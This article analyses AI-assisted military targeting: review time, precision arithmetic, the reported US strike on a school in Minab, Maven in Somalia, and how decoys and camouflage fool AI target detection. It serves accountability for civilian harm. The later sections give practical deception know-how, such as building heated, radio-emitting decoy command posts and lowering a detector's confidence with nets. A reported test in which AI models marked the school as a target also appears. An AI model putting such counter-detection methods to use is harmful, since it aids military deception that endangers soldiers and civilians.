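A reviewer checking whether the truck is a launcher would need to see the original image and its date, as well as the box around the vehicle. A confidence score is more useful if the screen also shows the next most likely label, "tanker", and any doubts an analyst recorded. The reviewer should know what the software is bad at identifying, such as half-hidden vehicles in winter, and should look for evidence that doesn't come from the same sensor or database. The reviewer must also see what is near the truck to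 judge the risk to civilians.

Explanations written by the software are a poor substitute for a reviewer's own check. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A headquarters could instead have reviewers label the vehicle before they see the software's answer, as in the West Point experiment. This would take longer, but a disagreement would show that the reviewer had made a separate judgement.

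Reviewers also need the authority to reject a target, postpone a strike or send a drone for another look, without pressure from superiors for more targets. The ICRC notes that the US Army recognises "tactical patience", or slowing down before an attack, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

Outsiders can judge the quality of reviews only if the military records what each reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. The military may not record even basic facts. According to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), when the Pentagon was asked about reportedly AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

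In 72 seconds, a reviewer could look at the image, read the score and compare the location with the no-strike list. If the image were unclear, the reviewer would not have time to get another one, because a drone usually needs longer than that to reach the site.

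## How many mistakes does high volume produce, and who is harmed?

A 72-second check may be good enough if nearly everything on the list is a real target. The share of real targets on the list depends partly on the software and partly on how rare real targets are among the things it searches.

Suppose a detector searches a region with 100,000 vehicles and buildings, of which 1,000 are real targets. Its recall is 90 per cent, so it flags 900 of the targets. Its false-positive rate is 2 per cent, so it also wrongly flags 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless objects. Only 900 of the 2,880 flagged objects, or 31 per cent, are real targets.

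People then review the flagged objects. In the table, careful and hurried reviewers both keep 95 per cent of the real targets, but careful reviewers remove 90 per cent of the false positives and hurried reviewers remove 50 per cent.

| Review | Real targets approved | Harmless objects approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Hurried | 855 | 990 | 46% |
| Careful | 855 | 198 | 81% |

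A detector that correctly ignores 98 per cent of harmless objects can still produce a list made up mostly of harmless objects. In this example, nearly one approved object in five is harmless even after careful review. The numbers are invented, and a real staff would also use other sensors and what it knows about the enemy.

Precision also falls as a campaign succeeds. If the attacker destroys 800 of the 1,000 targets, the same detector finds 180 of the remaining 200 and still flags 1,980 harmless objects. Its precision drops to 8 per cent. Careful review raises precision to only 46 per cent, no better than hurried review achieved at the start.

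A staff can improve precision by searching only where targets are common. Suppose 800 of the original 1,000 targets are among the 10,000 objects nearest to known bases. If the detector searches only those, it flags 720 real targets and 184 harmless objects, so precision is 80 per cent. The staff miss the 200 targets elsewhere, and the remaining mistakes endanger people who live, work or go to school beside a base.

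### The error rate and the number of errors

The error rate is the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing, and a force can lower it while hitting more wrong things in total. If the staff in the example review carefully but handle five times as many objects, they approve 4,275 real targets and 990 harmless objects, which is as many harmless objects as hurried reviewers approved at the original volume. A force that carries out five times as many strikes must cut its error rate to a fifth to keep the number of errors the same.

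Whether the error rate or the total number of mistakes matters more depends on what the force would have done without the software. If it would have attacked the same targets anyway, only more slowly, the error rate is the fair comparison. If the software adds targets the force would not otherwise have attacked, the civilians hit by mistake in those extra strikes are additional casualties, even if the error rate has fallen. Even a small error rate can affect many people when the list is long. The 10 per cent rate reported for Israel's Lavender would mean 3,700 mistakes on a list of 37,000 people.

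The number of mistaken strikes in the Iran campaign is not public, and neither is the number of people they harmed. US forces say how many targets they struck, but not how many they misidentified. Auditors could estimate the error rate by investigating a random sample. If they checked 300 of the 13,000 targets and found no mistakes, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below about 1 per cent, which would still allow up to about 130 mistaken targets. They would also have to record the harm from each mistake, since hitting an empty shed and hitting a full school each count as one error.

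### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven appear in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone attributes the figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they predate the war in Iran, for which no accuracy figures appear to be public. The 18th Airborne Corps' developers worked in 90-day cycles, so they could have revised the models several times before the war began.

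Livingstone doesn't say which objects or images the test used, or what counted as correct. The 60 per cent score probably comes from a narrow test, such as labelling pictures of military equipment. It can't be the share of all objects in a normal scene that the software classifies correctly, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent in the example above. A narrow test leaves out most of the harmless objects that cause false positives, so it can't show what share of a real target list would be wrong.

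The analysts' advantage over the software, 84 per cent to 60, is in judging an object they are already looking at, and it doesn't show that they would find more targets. US officers have said that analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence their forces collect. If 100 launchers were spread evenly through that intelligence and both figures measured recall, the analysts would find three or four launchers and the software, searching everything, would find 60.

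Figures published since 2024 mostly describe older systems. According to Katrina Manson's 2026 book, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Livingstone also recalls an experimental US Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, with a confidence score of 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Because the program's confidence was so much higher than its accuracy, raising the confidence threshold would have removed few of the mistakes.

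### The strike on the school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the Iran war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the war's first day. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), staff telephoned parents to fetch their children early when news came that bombs were falling on Tehran. One father heard the explosions ten minutes after collecting his ten-year-old son. He had also offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on the way.

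After months of work, Airwars has named 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. It estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. Some reports give higher figures, such as the 168 children and 14 adults that Egypt Independent attributes to Iranian state media, but Airwars' list of names is better evidence.

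President Trump at first said Iran had struck the school, without giving evidence. The investigative group Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed fragments of a Tomahawk. ProPublica noted that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and sources told The Washington Post (2026) the same. It is still unclear how many missiles hit the school itself. The Associated Press found that the attack struck at least five buildings in the walled compound the school shared with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base.

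### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the base. A wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Livingstone cites. By 2018, images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected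 the database entry, which still described it as a naval facility.

CENTCOM drew up the coordinates from this outdated record, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old records against newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. They reportedly used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image of a football pitch. The image they used may have been older than reported, or somebody may have seen the pitch without realising what it meant.

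The US military had other chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked the intelligence agencies to vet them, a step US doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

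No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site either. This review was not required, and few specialists were left to do it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team from ten to one. These details come from NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists, which people there knew were out of date.

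The building was in a fixed location, so CENTCOM could have checked it weeks before the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially in an operation launched by choice.

In March, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using such old intelligence breached the duty to take precautions. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a US war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". In November, Iran said it had taken the case to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Iranian state television as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Iran Launches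 Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

Investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further study. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by late November, although it took responsibility within a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

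### The part AI played in Minab

No public evidence shows that an algorithm examined the school and mistook it for a base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting also does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack it. Officials told Bloomberg that the school entered MSS with its old military classification, among many other possible targets, and that MSS recommended it as a target for the first day. This is consistent with the Arms Control Association's report that senior US officials said MSS helped them identify the most important targets.

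If that account is right, the record was already wrong when the software ranked it. A more accurate detector would have helped only if someone had used it to look at the building again.

Officials also told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on the AI in MSS and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that people were to blame, not AI.

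These accounts agree more than they seem to. Assuming that a program does a check, when nobody has confirmed that it does, is a human mistake, but people make it only when they have such a program. The CENTCOM staff may have taken the absence of a warning as proof that someone, or something, had checked, which is a form of automation bias that the West Point experiment did not test.

AI may also have contributed by speeding up the work. Officials said the order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. If MSS let the same staff prepare a much longer list, each target may have received less attention. But the Guard's naval sites were high priorities and the false record was years old, so a slower staff with older tools might have attacked the same building.

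The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder says Claude, then part of MSS, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on 12 March whether MSS had helped identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation. The system's logs might resolve much of this uncertainty.

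The evidence so far suggests that the outdated record and the missing checks were the main causes of the mistake. Misplaced trust in the software probably made the mistake easier to overlook, but how much difference it made is unknown.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

To test whether AI changes the usual level of harm, which a single disaster can't show, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there. The Intercept published the study in November 2026 with Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Airwars' own version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase to December 2017, based on Manson's reporting. The figures in the first, second and fourth rows below come from Bot Mutiny's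 summary, and the third row is derived from them.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Documented civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes grew. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

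The rise in the number of strikes that harmed civilians is more certain than the rise in the rate. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes (14%) and at least 31 of the 153 later ones (20%) reportedly harmed civilians. If the risk per strike had stayed the same and the later number was 31, a gap in rates at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

The study can't separate Maven's effect from changes in policy. In March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted stricter Obama-era rules, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Under those rules, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Strikes had already surged by April 2017, eight months before Maven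 arrived.

The "before" period also includes about nine months under the looser rules, which blurs the comparison. Comparing only those months with the following two years would hold the rules more nearly constant but leave fewer strikes to analyse. An even better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could do this, because it rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample.

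Maven's first detectors worked so poorly that the analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them, which is another reason to doubt that Maven caused most of the increase. Analysts may have used later versions more.

Shabibi also concludes, correctly, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, but the same data can't rule out that it did. If the looser rules alone would have caused 100 deaths, Maven could have reduced them to 79, whereas if they would have caused 60, Maven might have added 19.

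The casualty figures are disputed. Airwars counts the lowest number of deaths its sources document for alleged US strikes, while US Africa Command accepts responsibility only when the evidence makes it more likely than not that a US strike caused the harm. Under that standard, the command did not accept reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths near the town of Jamaame in November 2025, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. It also did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. Airwars says its figures cover only documented cases, so the true toll could be higher.

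### Detecting a vehicle and identifying the people in it

Shabibi describes one strike in which Maven's part is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat says he was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

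The software correctly detected a vehicle, so this would count as a success in a test of object detection. If Barakat's account is correct, the mistake came when a commander in the middle of a raid concluded that the people inside were a threat. Better recall doesn't always protect civilians, since the vehicle might have driven on unnoticed without Maven.

Where a military tests new software also affects who is harmed by its mistakes. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars of the time. Although Manson writes that the operational risks of "messing up" were lower there, that was true only for the military and not for the people beneath the drones.

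Reporters backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars' data to examine 884 air operations by the United States and its coalitions in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that they found at least 3,336 civilians killed or wounded between 2007 and May 2025, including 1,286 children. Night attacks caused the largest share of the casualties. Bryant explained that a suspect is easier to find at home at night, when children and other relatives are there too. The review does not separate strikes that used AI from the rest, but it shows why software that gets better at locating a person can put a household in more danger.

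### The case that AI can reduce harm

Defenders of AI targeting argue that software could have prevented most of the failures in Minab. A program could compare every entry on a target list with recent satellite images, public maps and the databases that nobody had linked. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. In Minab, such a program could have found the wall, the pitch, the website and the analyst's note from 2019.

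Using AI to search a target list for mistakes also avoids much of the base-rate problem, because a false alarm leads only to a second look, whereas a false alarm in a search for new targets can lead to an attack on a harmless object. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten that have become civilian, and the software flags nine of them along with 40 that are still military. Only 18 per cent of its alarms are correct, but checking all 49 for half an hour each takes about 25 hours and may prevent nine wrongful strikes.

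Since the strike, CENTCOM has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has also reportedly changed its software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. No published figures appear to show how many targets these checks have removed or how many mistakes they still miss.

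A test published in November 2026 suggests that satellite images alone may not be enough to keep AI models from marking a school as a military target. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave 14 general-purpose models satellite images of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or list military targets. One image showed a playground with children. The Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, published by Albeu, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of the standard runs. A Bulgarian report, *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели*, says that OpenAI's models were among the best but also made mistakes.

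Anthropic replied that the uses in the test clearly break its rules, and that the test measures image recognition rather than Claude's part in any real operation. Vals did not test MSS, and asking a model to list targets makes it more likely to report some. A program might do better if it were asked whether anything in the picture looks like a school, especially if it could also read a map. The result still makes it less likely that newer images alone would have saved the school.

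Defenders also argue that AI frees time for careful review, which in the example at the start cuts the number of harmless objects let through from 990 to 198. There is no public evidence that US commanders used the saved time this way in Iran. If CNN's sources are right, the software already warned that intelligence was old, and officials ignored the warnings to save time. A better warning would not have helped unless someone had the authority to hold back a target until the intelligence was checked.

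## How do decoys and camouflage defeat AI-based target finding?

An enemy can deliberately cause mistakes like those in the earlier examples, where the software mistook fuel tankers for launchers. Decoys, which are false objects or signals meant to pass for real targets, add false positives and so lower precision. Camouflage makes the software miss real targets, which lowers recall. Both work better if the enemy knows what the software responds to.

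### Learning what the system looks for

A defender knows where it parked its launchers, so after each raid it can compare those the attacker hit with those it missed. Suppose 40 launchers stood under ordinary nets and 40 under nets that also hold in heat, and the attacker hit 24 of the first group and 6 of the second. The difference would suggest that the attacker relies partly on heat sensors, and the defender could infer this without seeing the attacker's software. A defender facing 340 strikes a day gathers such evidence much faster than one facing ten.

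The defender can draw the wrong lesson from a launcher's survival, because a reviewer may have rejected it as a target or the attacker may have had no missile to spare. If the defender assigns the two kinds of net at random within each site, a missile shortage should affect both equally, making the comparison fairer.

A defender can get an answer sooner by using bait, for example by setting out one dummy launcher with a working radio and one without, then seeing which draws a drone. Accurate feedback makes a deception more likely to succeed, according to one of ten maxims that *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) traces to a 1981 CIA research project. US forces also use bait, including the ADM-160, a decoy that looks like an aircraft on radar. An air-defence crew that switches on its radar to follow one gives away the radar's position. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy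 Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage from Iran as the clearest evidence yet that US forces fly these decoys there.

Defenders can also detect some sensors. Radar sends out pulses that a receiver on the ground can pick up, so defenders know when to stay under cover. Cameras and listening aircraft only receive, so defenders can't detect them this way. Dolan (2025), a US Army captain who trains battalion intelligence staffs, points out in *Like Moths to a False Flame* that a unit under radio surveillance therefore gets its first chance to act when a drone comes to check.

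A defender can also test its camouflage before a war. It can buy commercial satellite images of its own launchers, run them through its own detector and keep changing the camouflage until the detector misses them. The attacker's model will differ, but it probably relies on some of the same shapes.

### Hiding, dispersal and changed signatures

A vehicle's signature is whatever a sensor can pick up from it, such as its shape, heat, radar echo or radio signals. Most concealment methods hide only some of these.

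| Method | What it works against | What can counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels and bunkers | Nearly all sensors overhead | Long observation of the entrances |
| Smoke | Cameras | Synthetic aperture radar |
| Dispersal | Searches for typical groups of vehicles | Software that searches many small sites |
| Nets and coatings | The kinds of sensor they are made for | A different kind of sensor |
| Painted or inflatable decoys | Cameras | Heat sensors and radar |
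| Radio silence | Listening aircraft | Cameras and radar |
| False radio traffic | Listening aircraft | A drone that looks at the site |

Russian forces commonly use smoke and mist generators to obscure important sites in satellite pictures, according to Ryan and Singer. A radar satellite can still image the building, but the attacker then has one source instead of two. Bunkers hide a launcher from almost every sensor until it has to come out to fire.

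Dispersal forces an attacker to make many discoveries instead of one, though it doesn't blind any sensor. An attacker who finds a depot may find 20 vehicles at once, but if those vehicles are spread across 20 woods, each requires its own discovery, review and weapon. Russian units spread out after Ukraine received American HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* recounts that during NATO's air war over Kosovo, Serb forces moved in small groups at night, then hid in woods or among civilians. Hiding among civilians also puts those civilians in the way of the next strike. Target-finding software is better suited to overcoming dispersal than any of the other methods because it can search thousands of woods, but dispersal still takes up reviewers' time and uses up weapons.

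Camouflage can work by lowering the model's confidence score, even if the vehicle remains visible. The launcher in the earlier example scored 0.84. If a net that breaks up its outline lowers the raw number for "launcher" from 4 to 2.5, the score drops to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.7, the launcher never appears on the analyst's screen, although a person looking at the picture might recognise it at once. Some printed patterns go further and are designed to mislead a particular kind of model.

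The defender can also make one vehicle resemble another. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reports that Chinese forces are learning to do this with coatings and emitters that imitate a different vehicle's profile, even its engine vibration. A Chinese company, Huaqin Technology, markets camouflage that is supposed to hide radar, heat and visual signatures together. That would remove the main weakness of ordinary nets, but the claim comes from advertising rather than testing.

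A force can mislead an enemy by changing its habits, even when all the enemy's sensors work correctly. In 1973 Egypt passed off its preparations for war against Israel as routine exercises. In 2024 Ukraine massed troops in its Sumy region, apparently to defend it, and then sent them across the border into Russia's Kursk region. Observers could see the troops but misread their purpose. The same trick can fool software that looks for patterns over time. If a fuel lorry visits an empty shed every evening, a model may wrongly classify the shed as a launcher site.

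### Building a decoy that passes a second look

Dolan explains how an American battalion could protect its command post against Russian or Chinese forces. He says these forces listen for radio signals, send a drone to confirm the location and then fire artillery. A decoy has to fool both the radio search and the drone.

A decoy command post first needs real radios, including the vehicle computer that constantly transmits its position. Soldiers commonly assume this signal is too weak to detect, but Dolan says it can be detected. To fool drones, the crew adds vehicles, tents, broken antennas and mock generators. They pipe exhaust from the towing vehicle through a mock generator so it looks warm to a heat sensor, then withdraw several hundred metres and operate the radios by wire. A special cable lets the decoy rebroadcast the real command post's messages, so the stronger signal comes from the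 decoy while the real post transmits at low power. Soldiers at the real post can place its antennas more than two miles away, and they fold up its tents when somebody reports a drone.

Jones's lemma, named after R. V. Jones, a British scientific adviser in the Second World War, explains this effort. As Ryan and Singer report it, the lemma holds that deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but that the victim is more likely to believe it if the deceiver controls more of those channels. So combining sensors defeats cheap decoys but can make good ones more convincing. A heat image exposes a plain inflatable launcher. If the decoy has a heater and a radio, its appearance, heat and radio signals all match a real launcher's, which gives an analyst who trusts sensor fusion three reasons to approve the strike.

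Better decoys cost more, and they take radios, vehicles and soldiers away from the fighting. Dolan gives no figures for how often such decoys have fooled anyone in training.

### What 600 decoys cost each side

An invented example shows why a defender might still find decoys worthwhile. The defender has 200 launchers and puts out 600 decoys at $50,000 each, for a total of $30 million. The attacker's software flags 180 of the launchers (90 per cent) and 240 of the decoys (40 per cent), so only 43 per cent of the 420 flagged objects are real. If the attacker fires a $1 million missile at each flagged object, it spends $240 million attacking decoys.

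The attacker may consider that acceptable, since it also hits 180 launchers. The decoys do more harm if it has only 200 missiles. Those would have been enough for all 180 launchers it had found, but because it can't tell launchers from decoys, it hits about 86 launchers and fires the other 114 missiles at decoys.

Reviewers can reduce the number of missiles wasted on decoys, but checking the decoys takes time. At half an hour each, checking 420 objects takes 210 hours, compared with 90 hours for the launchers alone. If reviewers have only 90 hours, they can spend about 13 minutes on each object. If the full half-hour check removes three-quarters of the decoys but also rejects one launcher in ten, the attacker fires at 162 launchers and 60 decoys. The attacker saves $198 million in missiles, but 18 launchers survive because reviewers mistook them for decoys, so decoys can protect launchers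 even when no one fires at the decoys.

The cost of the wasted shots depends heavily on the weapon. If the attacker uses cheap guided bombs at $50,000 each, the 240 wasted shots cost $12 million, less than the defender spent on decoys. This matters for Iran because US aircraft could drop cheaper bombs there. The reviewers spend the same number of hours whatever the bomb costs.

### The exercise at Zhurihe

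Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese army training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which decoys defeated AI-assisted targeting. The Blue Force attacked the Red Force's artillery at night and seemed to be destroying it in waves. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, exercise control called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. The Red commander had spread decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had mistaken these for real targets, and its guns had revealed their positions by firing.

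As in Dolan's last step, each shot at a decoy gives the defender a target, because radar can trace the shell's path back to the gun. The risk is greatest for artillery, which fires from within the enemy's reach. A ship that launches a Tomahawk from hundreds of kilometres away reveals much less about its position, so the result probably wouldn't apply to the US campaign against Iran.

The Chinese army ran the exercise, judged the outcome, and presumably gave the first account of it. Defense One doesn't give its source, the date, the number of decoys or how much of Blue's targeting depended on software. The report is decent evidence that Chinese units practise this kind of trap, but it is little help in estimating how often one would work against a real enemy.

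### Deception in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine constantly deceive each other, but few figures are public. Ryan and Singer write that Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people choosing what to shoot at. Ukraine also sends decoys with its long-range strikes. In December 2024, before an attack near Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers that played recorded voices behind Russian lines. Dozens of ground robots then attacked elsewhere and took a trench.

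In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones close to Russian airbases in lorry trailers and used them to hit a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) cites the attack as evidence against the belief that satellites, phones and AI would expose military plans in advance. Singer and Ryan argue that such surprises would be impossible if the battlefield were truly transparent.

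That is a good argument against complete transparency, but a few successes don't show how often deception fails. It failed in Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, for example. Russian commanders knew roughly where and when the attack would come because of leaked Western documents, public statements and intercepted Ukrainian communications, none of which nets or dummy tanks could have countered.

Most of these cases also concern people rather than software. The decoy calculation requires knowing how many decoys each side put out, how many the enemy's software flagged and how many drew fire. Ryan and Singer don't give those figures, and no public source seems to.

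### Iranian decoys in 2026

Iran was using large numbers of decoys, including dummy missile launchers, according to US intelligence reports described in a New York Times story of 3 April (summarised in The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*). Analysts couldn't tell how many of the launchers hit by US and Israeli forces were real. Iran was also repairing underground bunkers and silos, often within hours of a strike.

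Estimates of Iran's surviving missile launchers varied widely. Those in the table come from The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026, relaying Bloomberg), CSIS, Rediff's *US intel report counters Trump on Iran's missile capability* (2026) and Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. The first two rows show the launchers left after subtracting those Israel said it had destroyed or disabled.

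| Date | Whose estimate | Share of launchers left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Israeli military | About 33% |
| Day 16 of the war | Israeli military | 30% |
| Early April | US intelligence | Nearly 50% |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 75% of mobile launchers |

If all four estimates measured the same thing, Iran regained 45 per cent of its launchers between the middle of March and May. Dummies in the Israeli count could explain part of the gap. So could repairs, because some launchers may have been disabled rather than destroyed, and a ceasefire had given Iran about a month without full-scale attacks. The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* reports that Iran had also regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. Any launchers trapped inside would have come back into use, which would add to the gap even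 if Iran had used no decoys. The Pentagon rejected the gloomier assessments, and The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman calling the campaign "a historic accomplishment".

Other claims are weaker. In March, the Turkish agency Ilkha said Iran had painted life-size aircraft on the ground, and an independent analyst, Patricia Marins, suggested that a helicopter in an Israeli strike video was one of these paintings. Soha's *Iran lừa Mỹ và Israel?* notes that neither the United States nor Israel had confirmed this. A painting has no height and no engine, so a radar or heat image should expose it. In July, Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) said strike footage showed US forces hitting empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Press TV is Iranian state media and had an incentive to choose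 footage that made US forces look foolish.

The report of dummy launchers is believable partly because it comes from US intelligence, which gains nothing by admitting that it has lost count. But it gives no number of decoys and doesn't establish whether software or people mistook them for launchers. It does show that decoys keep working after a strike, because a commander who doesn't know how many real launchers were destroyed can't tell how many are left.

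### Does AI favour the hider or the finder?

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the next century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. The year after that period ended, US intelligence lost count of Iran's launchers. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 Australian defence paper, describes why people still disagree about the prediction. The paper rates AI as better and much faster than people at finding objects in clutter, but also as easy to fool.

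Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help the hider more than the finder. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) proposed "fog of war machines", software that plans deception automatically. Such a program would have complete data on its own side's forces. It could work out where to put decoys, which radios to switch on and which real vehicles to leave in view to confuse the enemy most. To make the fakes, it could use two neural networks, one that generates false sensor signatures and one that learns to detect them, each improving by competing with the other. The finder must train its software on whatever incomplete and possibly false data the hider lets it see.

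Lin's 2025 review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains a computer science argument from Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Extra sensors help rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but they also make the data harder to fit together. If three sensors each detect the same 10 vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the three sets of detections. With 20 vehicles, the number has 37 digits. This kind of problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case.

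Lin accepts the mathematics but points out that it concerns the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. An analyst who wants to know whether one truck is a launcher doesn't need the perfect match for every vehicle in the province. The counterargument is that approximations rely on assumptions, such as vehicles keeping to roads, which a clever opponent will deliberately violate. How much this matters in practice depends on whether a hider can easily create hard cases, which nobody appears to have tested in public.

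Geist's other argument is simpler and, I would have thought, harder to escape.

Some of the data will be false, so the target-finding system needs a basis for deciding which data to ignore, and it can't get that basis from the same unreliable data.

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) discuss both arguments in a RAND report on how AI could change warfare. They expect the fog of war to persist even if AI processes the data from every sensor, because software can't analyse information it doesn't have. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the hiding side in the report would combine swarms of decoys with fake radio traffic and move its troops when no satellite was overhead. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so the report develops his view rather than independently confirming it.

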